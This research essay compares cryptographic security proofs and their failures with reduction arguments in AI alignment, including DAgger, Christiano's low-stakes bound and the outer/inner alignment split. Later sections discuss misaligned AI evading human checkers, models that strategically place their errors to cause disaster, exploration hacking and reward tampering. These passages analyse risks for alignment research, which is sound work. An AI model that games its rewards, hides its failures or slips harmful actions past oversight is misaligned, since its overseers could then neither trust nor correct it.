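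Sometimes the proof and the definition are sound, but the problem assumed to be hard turns out to be easy. In 2001 Schnorr noted that his blind signatures, which let people sign messages they cannot see, are secure against a user who opens several signing sessions at once only if a certain problem about linear equations is hard. In 2021 Benhamouda and colleagues found a fast algorithm for that problem. Koblitz and Menezes describe another scheme, whose designers claimed at least 80 bits of security based on a new problem about quadratic equations. Other researchers recovered the private keys for two of its proposed settings in 5 and 30 minutes.

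| Claim | Published | Fault published | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAEP resists the strong attacker | 1994 | 2001 | RSA version kept, with a new proof |
| Coron's loss for FDH is unavoidable | 2002 | 2012 | Proof with almost no loss, from a stronger assumption |
| OCB2 is secure | 2004 | 2018 | Broken |
| Bluetooth pairing is secure | 2009 | 2018 | Broken |
| Schnorr's equation problem is hard | 2001 | 2021 | Blind signatures insecure with simultaneous sessions |

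These delays are not unusual. Koblitz and Menezes list ten notable security proofs that contained errors. Seven of the proofs appeared at the field's two most prestigious conferences. Other researchers pointed out the errors in print two to eleven years later, and in six of the ten cases the delay was at least seven years.

### The dispute over provable security

In *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2004), Koblitz and Menezes argued that the theorem-and-proof style of pure mathematics is of limited relevance to cryptography and often produces misleading papers. The *Journal of Cryptology* printed the article as a "position paper", and its *Editor's Note* (2007) reported that some researchers thought it unsuitable for the journal. Koblitz then made similar criticisms in the *Notices* of the American Mathematical Society. Goldreich, Barak, Katz and Krawczyk replied in letters, and the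 blog post *The Swift-Boating of Modern Cryptography* (2007) defended the field.

Koblitz and Menezes grant that a proof makes authors precise and rules out whole categories of attack. But they complain that outsiders who hear "proof" assume certainty and may then stop looking for attacks. They prefer "argument", since people expect to be able to question an argument. They also object to researchers who call proofs essential but treat errors in them as minor.

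Koblitz and Menezes's best evidence is a case in which a proof seems to have made a design worse. In MQV, a protocol for agreeing on a secret key, each party checks the other's public key to prevent a known attack. In 2005 Krawczyk published a variant, HMQV, that left out the check to save time, because his security proof did not seem to need it. According to Koblitz and Menezes, the proof had flaws, and some versions of HMQV were open to the same attack. Krawczyk's letter disputed what Koblitz had written about this work.

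Goldreich (2006), in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, calls their claims "utterly wrong". His best point is that attackers act after the designer has finished and look for situations the designer did not imagine. Any intuition in the argument is the designer's, but "the intuition that really counts is the one of the adversary". A designer should therefore state the goal and the assumptions clearly and prove that the goal follows from the assumptions.

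He also explains why a proof that depends on an assumption is still worth having. People can judge a simple assumption, for example that some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, much better than a whole system. His example is the zero-knowledge proof, in which one person convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. This sounds impossible for hard problems, and the only reason to believe that such proofs exist is a theorem deriving them from functions that are hard to reverse. This defence works only if the assumption is simpler than the conclusion. Koblitz and Menezes complain that many newer assumptions are little more than a restatement of the security claim.

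The history of OAEP and OCB2 supports both sides. People trusted those proofs for years without checking them closely enough, as Koblitz and Menezes would expect. But the proofs were precise enough for a later reader to find the exact step that failed, which is much harder to do with an intuition. This seems to strengthen Goldreich's case for stating conditionals exactly, but it is no reason to trust a proof that few people have read.

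### Public attacks, competitions and machine-checked proofs

Cryptographers check one another's work mainly by publishing attacks. An attack is conclusive because anyone can run it. Inoue and Minematsu, for example, tested theirs on the reference code for OCB2.

Competitions concentrate this effort. In 2016 the US standards agency NIST invited researchers to submit schemes that would resist quantum computers and to attack one another's entries. A scheme called SIKE reached the fourth round in July 2022. Later that month Castryck and Decru published an attack that recovered a key for its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core.

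Researchers can find errors in claimed attacks quickly. On 10 April 2024 Yilei Chen posted a paper claiming a fast quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems, which concern finding short distances in grids of many dimensions. Many schemes designed to resist quantum computers rely on such problems being hard. Within eight days Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick had each found an error in the ninth step, and Chen withdrew the claim. By contrast, the error in OCB2's proof went unnoticed for fourteen years. Experts had an urgent reason to check Chen's algorithm because it threatened schemes that many people relied on, and they have less reason to check a proof that a scheme is secure.

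Computers can check proofs too. *Formally Certifying the Security of Digital Signature Schemes* (Zanella-Béguelin, Grégoire and colleagues, 2009) gives machine-checked versions of two proofs for FDH, one by Bellare and Rogaway and one by Coron. Such a check can catch a missing step like the one in OAEP, but it cannot show whether the definitions match the real device. Researchers had analysed an option in TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects most web traffic, by hand and with automated tools before Drucker and Gueron found an attack on it in March 2019. The attack makes a client mistake the identity of the party it is connected to. Drucker and Gueron warned that automatic proofs may be wrong or incomplete when the model leaves out assumptions.

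### Comparison with alignment claims

Anyone with the public key can check whether a forged signature is valid. Alignment researchers have no agreed definition of a successful attack, and they might not recognise one in the cases that worry them most. For example, Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case that includes a step from good debating to honesty. A counterexample to that step would be a model that debates well by persuading the judge of false answers. Showing this requires someone to know that the answers are false, but developers want to use debate for questions that people cannot answer unaided.

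The RSA problem has also withstood decades of attempts to solve it, and the FDH proof shows that a working forger would solve it. UK AISI's argument has to assume that the model does not hold back in training and that the judge does not believe a bad argument, but neither failure would require solving a problem that has defeated experts. The assumptions may be true, but they concern particular models and people, and nobody has spent decades trying to refute them. There is also no formula like Coron's for how honest a model must be if judges decide 99 per cent of its debates correctly.

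Goldreich's argument for precision may still apply to alignment, since a capable model could find situations that its designers did not foresee. But the case of HMQV suggests that relying on a reduction can also create risk. A developer who believed that debate was enough to ensure honesty might drop a separate safeguard, such as monitoring the model's actions, because the argument did not seem to depend on it.

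## What an explicit conditional must contain

Bellare and Rogaway could calculate how much security their proof for full-domain hash establishes because they had stated every part of the conditional. Alignment researchers can rarely offer such a proof, but they can still state a reduction claim as an explicit conditional.

A complete claim has seven parts. It starts with the target problem and a standard for solving it. People can measure whether a driving system crashes more often than a good human driver, but they can argue indefinitely about whether it "is aligned". The subproblem also needs a standard. Developers may be able to find a training objective that is right on average but not one that is right on every input, so a claim that requires the second kind is much less useful to them.

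The claim must also list its bridging assumptions. OCB2 broke because the scheme violated an assumption in its own security proof. The construction is the procedure that turns a solution to B into a solution to A, like the program that uses a signature forger to invert RSA. If nobody can describe a construction, the author probably means only that solving B is necessary or helpful for solving A.

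The loss is how much the step weakens the guarantee or adds computation, and the scope is the range of situations the conclusion covers. The Bluetooth proof was correct, but its scope left out real devices. The conditional must also state the remainder and give some reason to think people can deal with it, since otherwise the claim is a poor reason to work on B.

### Imitating an expert

Machine learning offers a precedent that has all seven parts. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) studies how to train a program to imitate an expert, such as a person steering a kart in a racing game. The usual method is to record the expert and train the program to choose the expert's action in each recorded situation. Suppose the program then picks a different action in a fraction ε of those situations, and the task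 has T steps. The expected number of mistakes can exceed εT, because a mistake can take the program into a situation the expert never got into, such as the edge of the track, where it has had no training and may well make another.

If each step has a cost between 0 and 1, the program's total cost can exceed the expert's by up to T²ε, and on some tasks the excess does grow with the square of T. With T = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, εT is only 1, but T²ε is 1,000, which is the maximum total cost of a run of that length, so the bound rules nothing out.

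Actual damage can be severe without being total. Suppose a program must predict a sequence of 0s and 1s in which each item determines the next, and it must work from its own previous prediction. After one slip, it stays wrong until another slip happens to correct it. If it slips on 0.1% of steps, a formula that Ross and colleagues take from Kääriäinen gives about 284 wrong predictions over 1,000 steps. If it slips a tenth as often, the formula still gives about 47.

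Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It begins in the usual way, with a program trained on recordings of the expert. Then the program drives, and the expert says what they would have done in each situation it gets into. DAgger adds these answers to the earlier data and trains a new version on all of it. The driving, answering and retraining repeat for N rounds, and DAgger keeps whichever version did best in tests.

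The subproblem here is no-regret online learning. In each round, an online learner commits to a policy (a rule for choosing actions), finds out how well the policy did, and may then choose another for the next round. Its regret is its total shortfall compared with the single policy that would have done best over all the rounds. A no-regret learner's average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

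Let ε now stand for the error rate of the best single policy over all the situations that DAgger collected. If the training method is a no-regret learner, then DAgger's versions have an average error rate close to ε, with each version's errors counted in the situations that it got itself into. At least one version must do no worse than this average, so DAgger produces a program that rarely departs from the expert's choices in the situations it gets itself into, which are the ones it faces when it drives alone.

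The other step turns this error rate into a bound on total cost. Suppose the program drives for a while and then hands over to the expert. A run with the handover after step t is the same as a run with the handover one step earlier until step t, where the program chooses the action in the first run and the expert chooses it in the second. If both would choose the same action, the two runs have the same cost. If not, the first run costs at most u more, where u is the most extra cost that a single wrong action can cause when the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Moving the handover from the start of the task to the end, one step at a time, turns the expert's run into the program's run. The program disagrees with the expert about εT times, so its total extra cost is at most uTε.

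With T = 1,000, ε = 0.001 and u = 1, the extra cost is at most 1, plus a constant that does not grow with T. If the expert needs up to ten costly steps to recover from a mistake, u is 10 and so is the bound. If the expert cannot recover from some mistake, u can be 1,000 and the bound is as uninformative as before. The comparison with the usual method also slightly favors DAgger, because its ε covers a wider range of situations, including bad ones, and a program may need more capacity to reach 0.001 on all of them.

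Ross and colleagues' result also requires that someone be able to ask the expert about any situation the program gets into. The measure of error must be strongly convex, which roughly means shaped like a bowl, or else the developer must have some other no-regret learner. They note that this is a stronger assumption than in earlier reductions, which required only a good classifier. Besides the factor u, the reduction requires extra training. For u = 1, the theorem requires about T rounds when each round supplies unlimited data, and about T² when each round supplies only a few runs. For T = 1,000, T² is a million rounds, though they expect a finer analysis to reduce this to roughly T.

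The scope is also clear. DAgger matches the expert, on average, on the task where it trained, so if the expert drives badly, the program will too. The remaining problem is to find a class of policies that can copy the expert well, and researchers already had many supervised learning methods for this.

Experiments supported the claim. In the racing game, the usual method did not improve with more recordings, because the expert's laps were nearly all alike and never included a recovery from a mistake. DAgger's program stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds, far fewer than the theorem requires. In a version of Super Mario Bros., the usual method left Mario stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them and so never showed how to get free. DAgger's program also got stuck in its early rounds, but it collected the expert's advice in those positions and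 learned to escape.

### Christiano's low-stakes argument

Christiano's argument about the low-stakes setting has much the same structure. An AI makes T decisions, and he defines U[t](y) as the expected utility if the AI outputs y at decision t and then behaves as an aligned AI would at every later decision. The number ρ is the largest difference in U[t] between any two outputs, which is the most harm one decision can do. The number k is the delay before retraining, so developers can train the AI on everything up to decision t before it makes decision t + k. The target is a total utility within O(ρk√T) of an aligned model's, where O means "up to a constant factor".

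The proof begins by splitting the total shortfall into the shortfall at each decision. Suppose an aligned AI would achieve a utility of 100 over three decisions. The actual AI makes a poor first decision, and an aligned successor could then achieve at most 98. The actual AI's second decision is as good as the aligned one, so the figure stays at 98. Its third decision lowers the figure to 97. The shortfalls are 2, 0 and 1, which add up to the total shortfall of 3.

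They always add up in this way, because U[t] assumes aligned behaviour from the next decision on. The utility of the actual output at one decision therefore equals the utility of the aligned output at the next, so the terms in between cancel. This is the handover argument from DAgger, with an aligned model in place of the expert and ρ in place of u.

If developers could compute U[t], they could train the AI on it after every decision, and the AI's total shortfall would be the regret of an online learner. Christiano proposes training with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method, which adjusts a model slightly after each batch of examples to reduce its error. When losses are convex and regret is measured against a fixed model, the regret of SGD grows only as √T, so the average shortfall per decision shrinks as decisions accumulate.

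If ρ = 1, k = 10 and T = 1,000,000, the bound without its constant factor is 1 × 10 × 1,000 = 10,000. An AI that made the worst possible choice every time could lose 1,000,000, so the bound limits the shortfall to 1 per cent of that. With four times as many decisions, the bound doubles to 20,000, but the possible loss rises to 4,000,000, so the limit falls to half a per cent.

Now suppose a single decision can destroy everything, and everything is worth 1,000,000. Then ρ is 1,000,000 and the bound is 10 billion, ten thousand times what there is to lose. Faster retraining doesn't solve this, because the bound allows the loss of everything even with k = 1 and a single decision. For a million decisions with k = 10, the bound is informative only if ρ is below 100, which means each decision must put less than one ten-thousandth of the total at risk.

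The conditional must also give a number for the delay, because "we retrain often" is too vague. The bound improves on the worst possible outcome only when k√T is smaller than T, so T must be larger than k². A system that makes 1,000 decisions an hour and is retrained once a day has a k of 24,000, so the bound starts to help only after 576 million decisions, or about 66 years. This takes the formula literally, and a finer analysis might weaken the dependence on k.

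The target problem remains nontrivial even when stakes are low. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. People could still lose control gradually if they couldn't understand what each step was for. The AI needs a training objective that detects steps toward that loss of control, and he claims that finding one is the main difficulty left.

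| | DAgger | Low-stakes argument |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | An expert | An aligned model about as capable as the actual one |
| Most that one wrong step can cost | u | ρ |
| Guarantee | Within uTε of the expert, plus a constant | Within about ρk√T of the aligned model |
| Source of the training signal | The expert's answers | An objective that nobody yet knows how to write |
| Support for the learning step | A theorem for strongly convex losses | An analogy with convex losses |

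Christiano is open about which steps he argues heuristically. The most important concerns SGD, because the √T bound does not apply to neural networks, whose losses are not convex. He replies that if SGD fails to find the best settings, this hurts aligned and unaligned models alike, so the right reference is the best aligned model that SGD can find. A complete alignment method would have to explain anyway why finding an aligned model is not much harder than finding an unaligned one. This reply is reasonable, but it enlarges the subproblem, because developers now need an objective that is both good and easy to optimise.

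He also admits that nobody can compute the utilities. The best decision may depend on facts that people will not learn for years. He therefore lowers the target from doing as well as an aligned model to doing as well in expectation, given what people believe at the time. Anyone who uses the result must check that this weaker conclusion is enough for their purposes.

Two smaller gaps remain in Christiano's argument. First, the usual theorem compares the learner with one fixed model, but his aligned model changes as the AI does. He expects similar methods to cover a changing model, and says he would also accept a comparison with the single most competent aligned model at the end of training. Second, he works through only the case k = 1 and says longer delays are basically the same.

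With these repairs, the claim is roughly that if developers have an objective that scores outputs as U[t] would in expectation and that SGD can optimise about as easily as any other, and if ρk√T is small compared with what is at stake, then training on fresh data keeps the AI's total utility close to an aligned model's. The remainder is every situation in which ρk√T is not small compared with the stakes.

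This conditional is stronger because its main bridging assumption is about the world. Assuming instead that the AI is trying to optimise the true objective would assume away part of what a training method is supposed to achieve. In a discussion of his post, Christiano agreed with a reader that an assumption about the world is harder to exploit unfairly. If a training method creates high stakes of its own, its designer can't appeal to the low-stakes assumption. However, U depends partly on how developers train the AI, and Christiano concedes that this leaves some room for cheating.

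Another reader noticed that retraining moves the problem of generalisation from the model to the objective. The AI stays up to date, so it never has to make a large leap to unfamiliar situations, but the objective must give sound scores in every new situation as it arises. Christiano agrees that part of the problem belongs with the objective. He regards the step from questions people can evaluate to questions they can't as a core issue, inseparable from the rest of outer alignment.

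### Outer and inner alignment as a reduction

A claim that alignment reduces to outer alignment leaves inner alignment unsolved. Hubinger has written the split as a series of implications. Outer alignment holds if every model that performs optimally on the training objective, after perfect training on unlimited data, has aims that are good for people. Inner alignment is meant to ensure that the actual model's aims match that objective, even in new situations. If both conditions hold, the model's aims are good for people. To act well, the model must also pursue its aims competently in new situations, so on Hubinger's account outer and inner alignment together are not quite enough.

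The implications are plausible, though the terms are loose. One reader tried applying them to a well-meaning AI researcher who unwittingly builds a dangerous system, but could not tell in what sense the researcher lacks competence. It is harder to judge whether anyone can meet the premises.

Turner argues that these conditions are harder to meet than the original problem is to solve. He is criticizing a plan in which developers write an objective that captures what they want, train an AI on it, and get the AI to care about nothing else. For example, if an AI meant to make diamonds cares about getting a high score from a procedure that estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce, it will look for plans that fool the procedure. The developers would need a procedure that a superintelligent adversary cannot fool, and Turner is 95 per cent confident that any estimation procedure will have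 inputs that fool it. He adds that nobody has found a safe objective even for modest tasks, such as making a copy of one strawberry and doing nothing else.

Turner also thinks that the objective need not describe the goal. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first reward it for lifting its front paws. The trainer doesn't value lifted paws in themselves, but the treat leads the dog towards the behaviour the trainer wants. In his view, training signals shape a model much as a chisel shapes a statue without resembling it.

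Turner bases his argument against inner alignment on human beings. People learn partly from reward signals in the brain, but they don't simply pursue those signals. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends is not maximising his brain's reward. If human values came about through what this framework counts as inner alignment failures, then solving inner alignment rules out the only process known to have produced them. Turner counts this as only about one bit of evidence, which roughly doubles the odds against the framework.

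That seems about right, since human brains are a single case and differ from neural networks in many ways. The argument about fooling the scoring procedure is stronger, because it depends only on a capable optimiser and an imperfect score. Neither argument shows that alignment is easy by another route. One reader accepted that objectives merely shape models but drew the opposite conclusion from Turner's, that developers have even less control over the result than they thought. Turner deliberately proposes no replacement plan in the essay. He doesn't need one to make his point about the split, because anyone who recommends the split as a reduction should give a reason to think its parts are tractable.

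The framework assumed that the right way to build an aligned model is to find an aligned objective and then a model that optimises it. Hubinger has called this assumption "our biggest mistake in formulating that terminology". His defence also includes a looser definition, which he later offered Turner and which requires only that the model have the goal the objective describes.

Turner applied this to an AI that learns to reach a gold coin at the end of a maze. A person watches through one-way glass and presses a reward button when the AI appears to touch the coin. A clever enough AI could fool the person by putting a video screen over the window. But if training produces an AI that cares about gold coins, this weakness in the reward process does no harm, because the AI has no reason to exploit it.

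Hubinger affirmed a dialogue in which Turner set out this reading, and Turner objected to it less than to the strict version. The dialogue also records Hubinger's reservation that, in practice, developers would need more varied rewards to rule out an AI that also cares about silver coins, and might need other rewards to discourage deception. The looser definition makes outer alignment much easier, but an objective that fits several goals equally well can't by itself determine which goal the model acquires, so that becomes part of the inner alignment problem.

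Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, still sorted the difficulties into outer and inner alignment, but redefined both. Outer alignment became the problem of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, and inner alignment became the problem of ensuring that models behave well for the right reasons, so that people can trust them in situations nobody can check. He thought researchers had so far met only the easy versions of both, because people could still read a model's transcripts and see what had gone wrong. This division is a good way to list reasons for worry, but it doesn't include a claim that solving both problems would be enough.

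In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano objected that one can't look at an actual system and think, "oh yeah, that part's outer alignment and that part's inner alignment". He uses the terms mainly for a two-step plan of finding an objective and then building a system that adopts it. He added that even this plan uses "objective" in two different senses, as a score for judging systems and as a goal for a system to have.

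Some failures, such as a cow detector's reliance on grass, can count as either inner or outer misalignment. *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* gives the example of a question-answering AI that is rewarded for correct answers and kidnaps people to make them ask it easy questions. The post proposes that developers decide in advance which responsibilities belong to the objective and which to the training process. Anyone who claims a reduction and names a standard for each subproblem has to make the same decision.

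A comment on the post suggests narrowing the claim. Outer alignment could require only that good outcomes would follow if a particular AI, with its actual abilities and in its actual use, did its best to maximise the reward. Inner alignment could likewise need only to be good enough for that AI in that deployment. The objective then has to withstand only the adversary that developers actually face. Narrowing the claim answers part of Turner's objection, but developers must repeat the argument for each more capable system. The comment adds that developers can also guard against inner misalignment without achieving inner alignment, by restricting and monitoring a model that may be misaligned.

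The split has a target, subproblems and a simple construction, which is to train on the good objective with the method that makes models adopt it. It lacks an agreed standard for each subproblem and a reason to think that people can meet both. Turner's adversary is an obstacle to meeting a strict standard for outer alignment, and a loose standard leaves most of the difficulty in the rest of the problem.

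### Doubt along a chain

An argument that depends on several uncertain premises can be much less likely to hold than any one of them. Suppose someone judges each of five independent premises to be 90 per cent likely. The probability that all five hold is then 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. For that probability to reach 90 per cent, each premise would need to be about 98 per cent likely.

Multiplying the links' separate probabilities also assumes that the links are independent. If no two links can fail together, the five 10 per cent doubts add up, and the argument holds with probability 50 per cent. If one underlying fact would break every link together, the probability is 90 per cent. In general, the probability is never lower than 100 per cent minus the sum of the doubts and never higher than the probability of the weakest link. Multiplication is exactly right, whatever the dependence, if each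 estimate is the probability that a link holds given that all the earlier ones hold.

Once someone grants the objective, the low-stakes argument has about five such links: the stakes really are low, SGD works on neural networks about as well as on convex problems, the changing reference does no harm, longer delays behave like k = 1, and doing well in expectation is good enough. The middle three all depend on how well theorems about online learning carry over to neural networks, so they would probably fail together. Someone who gives each link a 90 per cent chance of holding should therefore put the chance that all five hold somewhat above the 59 per cent they would get if the links were independent. A mistake about the stakes could have a cause unrelated to learning theory, such as an unnoticed way for one decision to disable a power grid.

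Real estimates can be combined in the same way. In early 2024 Hubinger gave three reasons why inner alignment might be a catastrophic problem. He put the chance of misalignment from scaling up pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, at 5 to 10 per cent. He put the chance that later training selects a misaligned persona at 10 to 15 per cent, and the chance that training on long tasks in the world produces agents that seek power at 20 to 25 per cent. Hubinger does not combine these figures. If the dangers are independent, the chance that at least one is catastrophic is 32 to 43 per cent. If no two can occur together, it is 35 to 50 per cent, and if they overlap completely, it is 20 to 25 per cent.

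By late 2025 he had lowered the figure for pre-training to between 1 and 5 per cent. If the doubts are independent, this lowers the combined figure only to between 29 and 39 per cent. Most of the total comes from the largest doubt, so researchers who want to strengthen a chain of reasoning usually gain most by working on its least certain step.

These figures measure how likely an argument is to hold, not how likely its conclusion is to be true. If one link in the low-stakes argument fails, a good objective might still be enough for a reason Christiano did not give. A second argument for the same conclusion therefore adds confidence, as long as it does not depend on the same doubtful link.

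## Worst-case, average-case and typical-case standards

A standard for solving a problem must specify which situations it covers. A worst-case guarantee covers every instance. For example, the developers of a driving system might guarantee that it never causes a crash, whatever the weather and whatever other drivers do. An average-case guarantee applies to average performance over a distribution of instances, such as at most one crash per ten million kilometres on the mix of roads where they tested the system. This means little unless the developers describe the mix. In a typical-case judgement, they judge that the system copes with the conditions it is likely to meet, usually without stating a distribution or a number.

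A worst-case guarantee lets people use a system anywhere, without knowing how often each situation arises. An average-case guarantee lets them predict the number of failures, provided that use roughly resembles testing. For example, if a system errs on 1 in 10,000 cases in testing, and no case is more than ten times as common in use as in testing, the system errs on at most 1 in 1,000 cases in use. This bound doesn't hold if someone can choose the cases, because they can make a rare case as common as they like. A typical-case judgement is a reason to go ahead while watching for trouble.

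"Worst-case" is a strong claim about an algorithm, which must then always work, but a weak claim about a problem's hardness, since a problem that is hard in the worst case may be easy nearly all the time. *Post-Quantum Security* (2024) gives the example of finding a prime factor of a number. No known method is fast for every number, but half of all randomly chosen numbers are even, so 2 is a factor. Cryptographers need randomly chosen keys to be hard to break, so RSA users multiply two large primes instead of picking any large number.

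### Reasons to assume the worst

Alignment researchers often assume that whatever can go wrong will. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris distinguishes several reasons for doing this, which he thinks people confuse.

The plainest reason to use a worst-case standard is that something is optimising against you. Suppose a misaligned AI proposes actions and ten clever people check each one for hidden dangers. Perhaps only a tiny share of possible actions would do harm and get past them, but the AI is searching for exactly those. Shlegeris therefore rejects the argument that things will probably be fine because few possible actions would be devastating. The adversary could also be a person or a different AI.

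Even without an adversary, a bad outcome is likely if most of the available outcomes are bad. Hubinger and others have argued that there are more ways for training to produce a deceptive model than a robustly aligned one. If so, SGD will probably produce a deceptive model. The share of aligned models matters here, because if half the models that SGD might find were aligned, developers would have an even chance of getting one.

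Shlegeris wrote the post after noticing that he had mixed up these two reasons himself and had been treating the training process as an adversary, like the model it produces. The difference affects what counts as progress. Suppose a misaligned model could get through its safety tests in 100 ways and the developers close off 90 of them. A capable model will use one of the other ten, so the developers have gained very little. Now suppose that one training run in ten would produce a misaligned model, and a new method cuts this to one in a hundred. Training could still produce a model that passes every test and then does harm, but the risk has fallen tenfold, because a model that is never produced can't do anything. The distinction is less clear if a half-trained model can influence its own training, as in exploration hacking, where it avoids highly rewarded behaviour so that training does not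 reinforce it.

Researchers may also assume the worst because they want a general solution. Cryptographers may assume that somebody reads every message, even though they do not believe this is usually true, because the assumption is simple and a method that works under it also works when nobody is reading. If they find no such method, they learn that they must keep eavesdroppers out in some other way. Shlegeris gives the example of researchers who expect to have some tools for looking inside models but assume they will have none, because they want a training method that does not depend on them.

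Another reason is that effort may achieve most in bad scenarios. Shlegeris supposes that the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, the logistic function, as alignment progress increases relative to the difficulty of the problem. A little progress then changes the chance of disaster most when that chance is 50 per cent, and about 25 times less when it is 1 or 99 per cent. Suppose a researcher thinks the problem is probably easy, with a 1 per cent chance of disaster, but gives a 10 per cent probability to a harder world where the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Weighted by probability, a little progress is worth nearly three times as much in the harder world. The easy world is the better target only if the harder one is less than about 4 per cent likely. By the same reasoning, pessimists should work on scenarios that are better than they expect. This argument leaves out how many people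 already work on each scenario and how quickly they can make progress there.

Finally, many small risks can add up. Shlegeris doubts that a terrorist will infiltrate the team labelling an AI's training data and poison it, but he thinks there are probably 100 scenarios about as plausible. If each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 9.5 per cent. He also passes on Ryan Greenblatt's more general point that people tend to be too optimistic about plans of any kind.

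When somebody objects that a scenario is far-fetched, the right answer depends on which of these reasons the speaker had.

| Reason | Answer to "that is far-fetched" | What would defeat the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Something is optimising against you | The action is unusual, but an adversary is searching for actions like it | There is no adversary, or harmful actions do not exist or are too hard to find |
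| Most options are bad | It isn't far-fetched; look at how common the bad options are | Evidence that bad options are rare |
| You want a general solution | It is unlikely, but a solution that covers it should also work in easier cases | A demonstration that the assumption makes the problem impossible |
| You aim effort where it matters most | It is unlikely, but work does the most good there | The scenario is too unlikely, or too many people already work on it |
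| Many small risks add up | This one probably won't happen, but it is worth removing all of them | The list is short, or the total is small |

The answers listed in the post commit the speaker to different beliefs, though one reviewer complained that they are only things to say when challenged. Mary Phuong, whom Shlegeris credits, suggested separating when to expect things to go badly from when to work on cases where they do. Someone who assumes the bad case because they want a general solution may agree that it probably won't happen. Showing that it is unlikely therefore doesn't refute them, and their assumption isn't evidence that it will happen.

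### Random errors and chosen errors

Suppose an AI system makes one million decisions and gets 1 in 10,000 wrong, or about 100 in total. Suppose also that 10,000 of the decisions affect the security of the computers it runs on, and that 50 errors among those would cause a disaster. If errors are independent and equally likely on every decision, about one security decision will be wrong, and the chance that 50 will be is about 1 in 10^65. If the system controls where it errs, it can cause the disaster with only half of its 100 errors.

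Both systems have the same error rate, so measuring it does not tell developers which one they have. They would have to look at where the errors occurred, and a test that gave the system no chance to cause a disaster might reveal no pattern.

The contrast depends on the errors having to fit together. If any 50 errors in the million decisions were enough, random errors would almost certainly cause the disaster too, since there are about 100 of them. To rule out the disaster without assuming anything about where the errors fall, developers need fewer than 50 errors in total, or a rate below 1 in 20,000. That is only a twofold improvement here, but the requirement gets stricter as the number of decisions grows. Over 100 million decisions, the rate would have to be below 1 in 2 million.

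Learning theory, the mathematics of how well systems generalise from examples, usually guarantees that a system succeeds with probability 1 − ε, where ε is a small error rate, and treats the failures as random draws from the data. UK AISI's alignment team writes in its research agenda that, for safety, the worst case is a model that can "strategically control the failures". The team adds that retraining a model during use would not make it perfectly honest, so retraining is not a complete solution where a single dishonest output could do serious harm.

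The team suggests some partial remedies. Developers could average over many outputs, so that no single one decides anything. Averaging removes random errors well, but it does little against a model that gives the same wrong answer every time. Another remedy, which the team calls unexploitable search, is to make the model choose at random among acceptable solutions. A software request has an enormous number of acceptable answers, and a model free to choose among them might pick one that leaves an opening for a later attack.

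In a comment on the agenda, a team member describes a standard for human judges that combines the two ways of treating errors. The researchers assume that people are wrong on a small fraction ε of questions, but not that they know which ones. The oversight procedure should detect when errors on some set of questions of that size would flip the answer, and report uncertainty. Suppose people make 100 judgements and at most one is wrong. One error cannot change an answer decided by majority when the judgements split 70 to 30, but it can change an answer that requires all 100 to be right.

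### From the average case to the worst case

An average-case solution does not normally give a worst-case one, but cryptographers have proved that it does for certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Ajtai's 1996 proof, the first of this kind, shows that anyone who can solve random instances of one lattice problem can approximately solve certain other lattice problems for every lattice. A cryptosystem designer can therefore generate keys at random and know that breaking them is at least as hard, in a loose sense, as approximately solving those other problems for the hardest lattice.

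The best-known reduction of this kind is in Oded Regev's 2005 paper *On Lattices, Learning with Errors, Random Linear Codes, and Cryptography*; the details here follow a later copy (Regev, 2024). The average-case problem is learning with errors (LWE), which is to recover secret numbers from equations that are slightly wrong. For example, suppose the secret numbers are a = 3 and b = 5, and only remainders after division by 11 are kept. The correct equations are 2a + 4b = 4 and 6a + 2b = 6, but the published ones are 2a + 4b ≈ 3 and 6a + 2b ≈ 7. Each right-hand side is off by only 1, yet solving the published equations as if they were exact gives a = 0 and b = 9. With exact equations the problem is easy at any size, but with errors and hundreds of unknowns nobody has an efficient method.

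Regev's proof starts with an arbitrary lattice and a solver for random LWE instances. It takes a random sample of lattice points, spread widely enough that their coordinates, when divided by the modulus (11 in the toy example), leave remainders that look uniformly random whichever lattice one started from. These remainders can serve as the coefficients of LWE equations that the solver can handle. Using the solver's answers and a step that needs a quantum computer, the procedure produces a new sample with less than half the spread. After 3n rounds, where n is the number of dimensions, the points are close enough together to solve the original problem approximately.

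Regev's proof needs a quantum computer for only one step, which uses a procedure that finds the lattice point nearest to a given position. Regev saw no way for an ordinary computer to use this procedure, because the only way to produce a suitable position seemed to be to start at a lattice point and move slightly away, in which case the nearest point is already known. A quantum computer can use the procedure to erase the known point from its memory, and the proof relies on this erasure. *Classical Hardness of Learning with Errors* (2013) gives a reduction that avoids the quantum step for moduli of practical size.

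Part of the loss in Regev's reduction is in the quality of the answer. For the settings in his encryption scheme, the reduction finds lattice vectors only to within a factor of about n^1.5 of the shortest possible, ignoring logarithmic factors. For n = 1,024, that is about 33,000. The reduction is also slow. Sarkar and Singha (2019), in *Verifying Solutions to LWE with Implications for Concrete Security*, put the overall loss at about 2^524 for n = 1,024, revising an earlier estimate of 2^504. The loss in Bellare and Rogaway's signature proof was about 2^60 by comparison. If somebody could solve LWE in 2^128 steps, Regev's reduction would give a lattice algorithm that takes about 2^652 steps. Known lattice algorithms are much faster than that, so such an attack would not contradict what cryptographers believe about lattice problems.

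Sarkar and Singha also found that one constant in Regev's proof, a test threshold of 0.02, would by itself require a dimension of about 400,000. The constant makes no difference asymptotically, so the problem shows up only when concrete numbers are put into the proof. A better choice of threshold removes it at practical sizes. In *Another look at tightness II*, Chatterjee, Koblitz and colleagues (2017) complain that leading researchers often fail to take such losses seriously enough.

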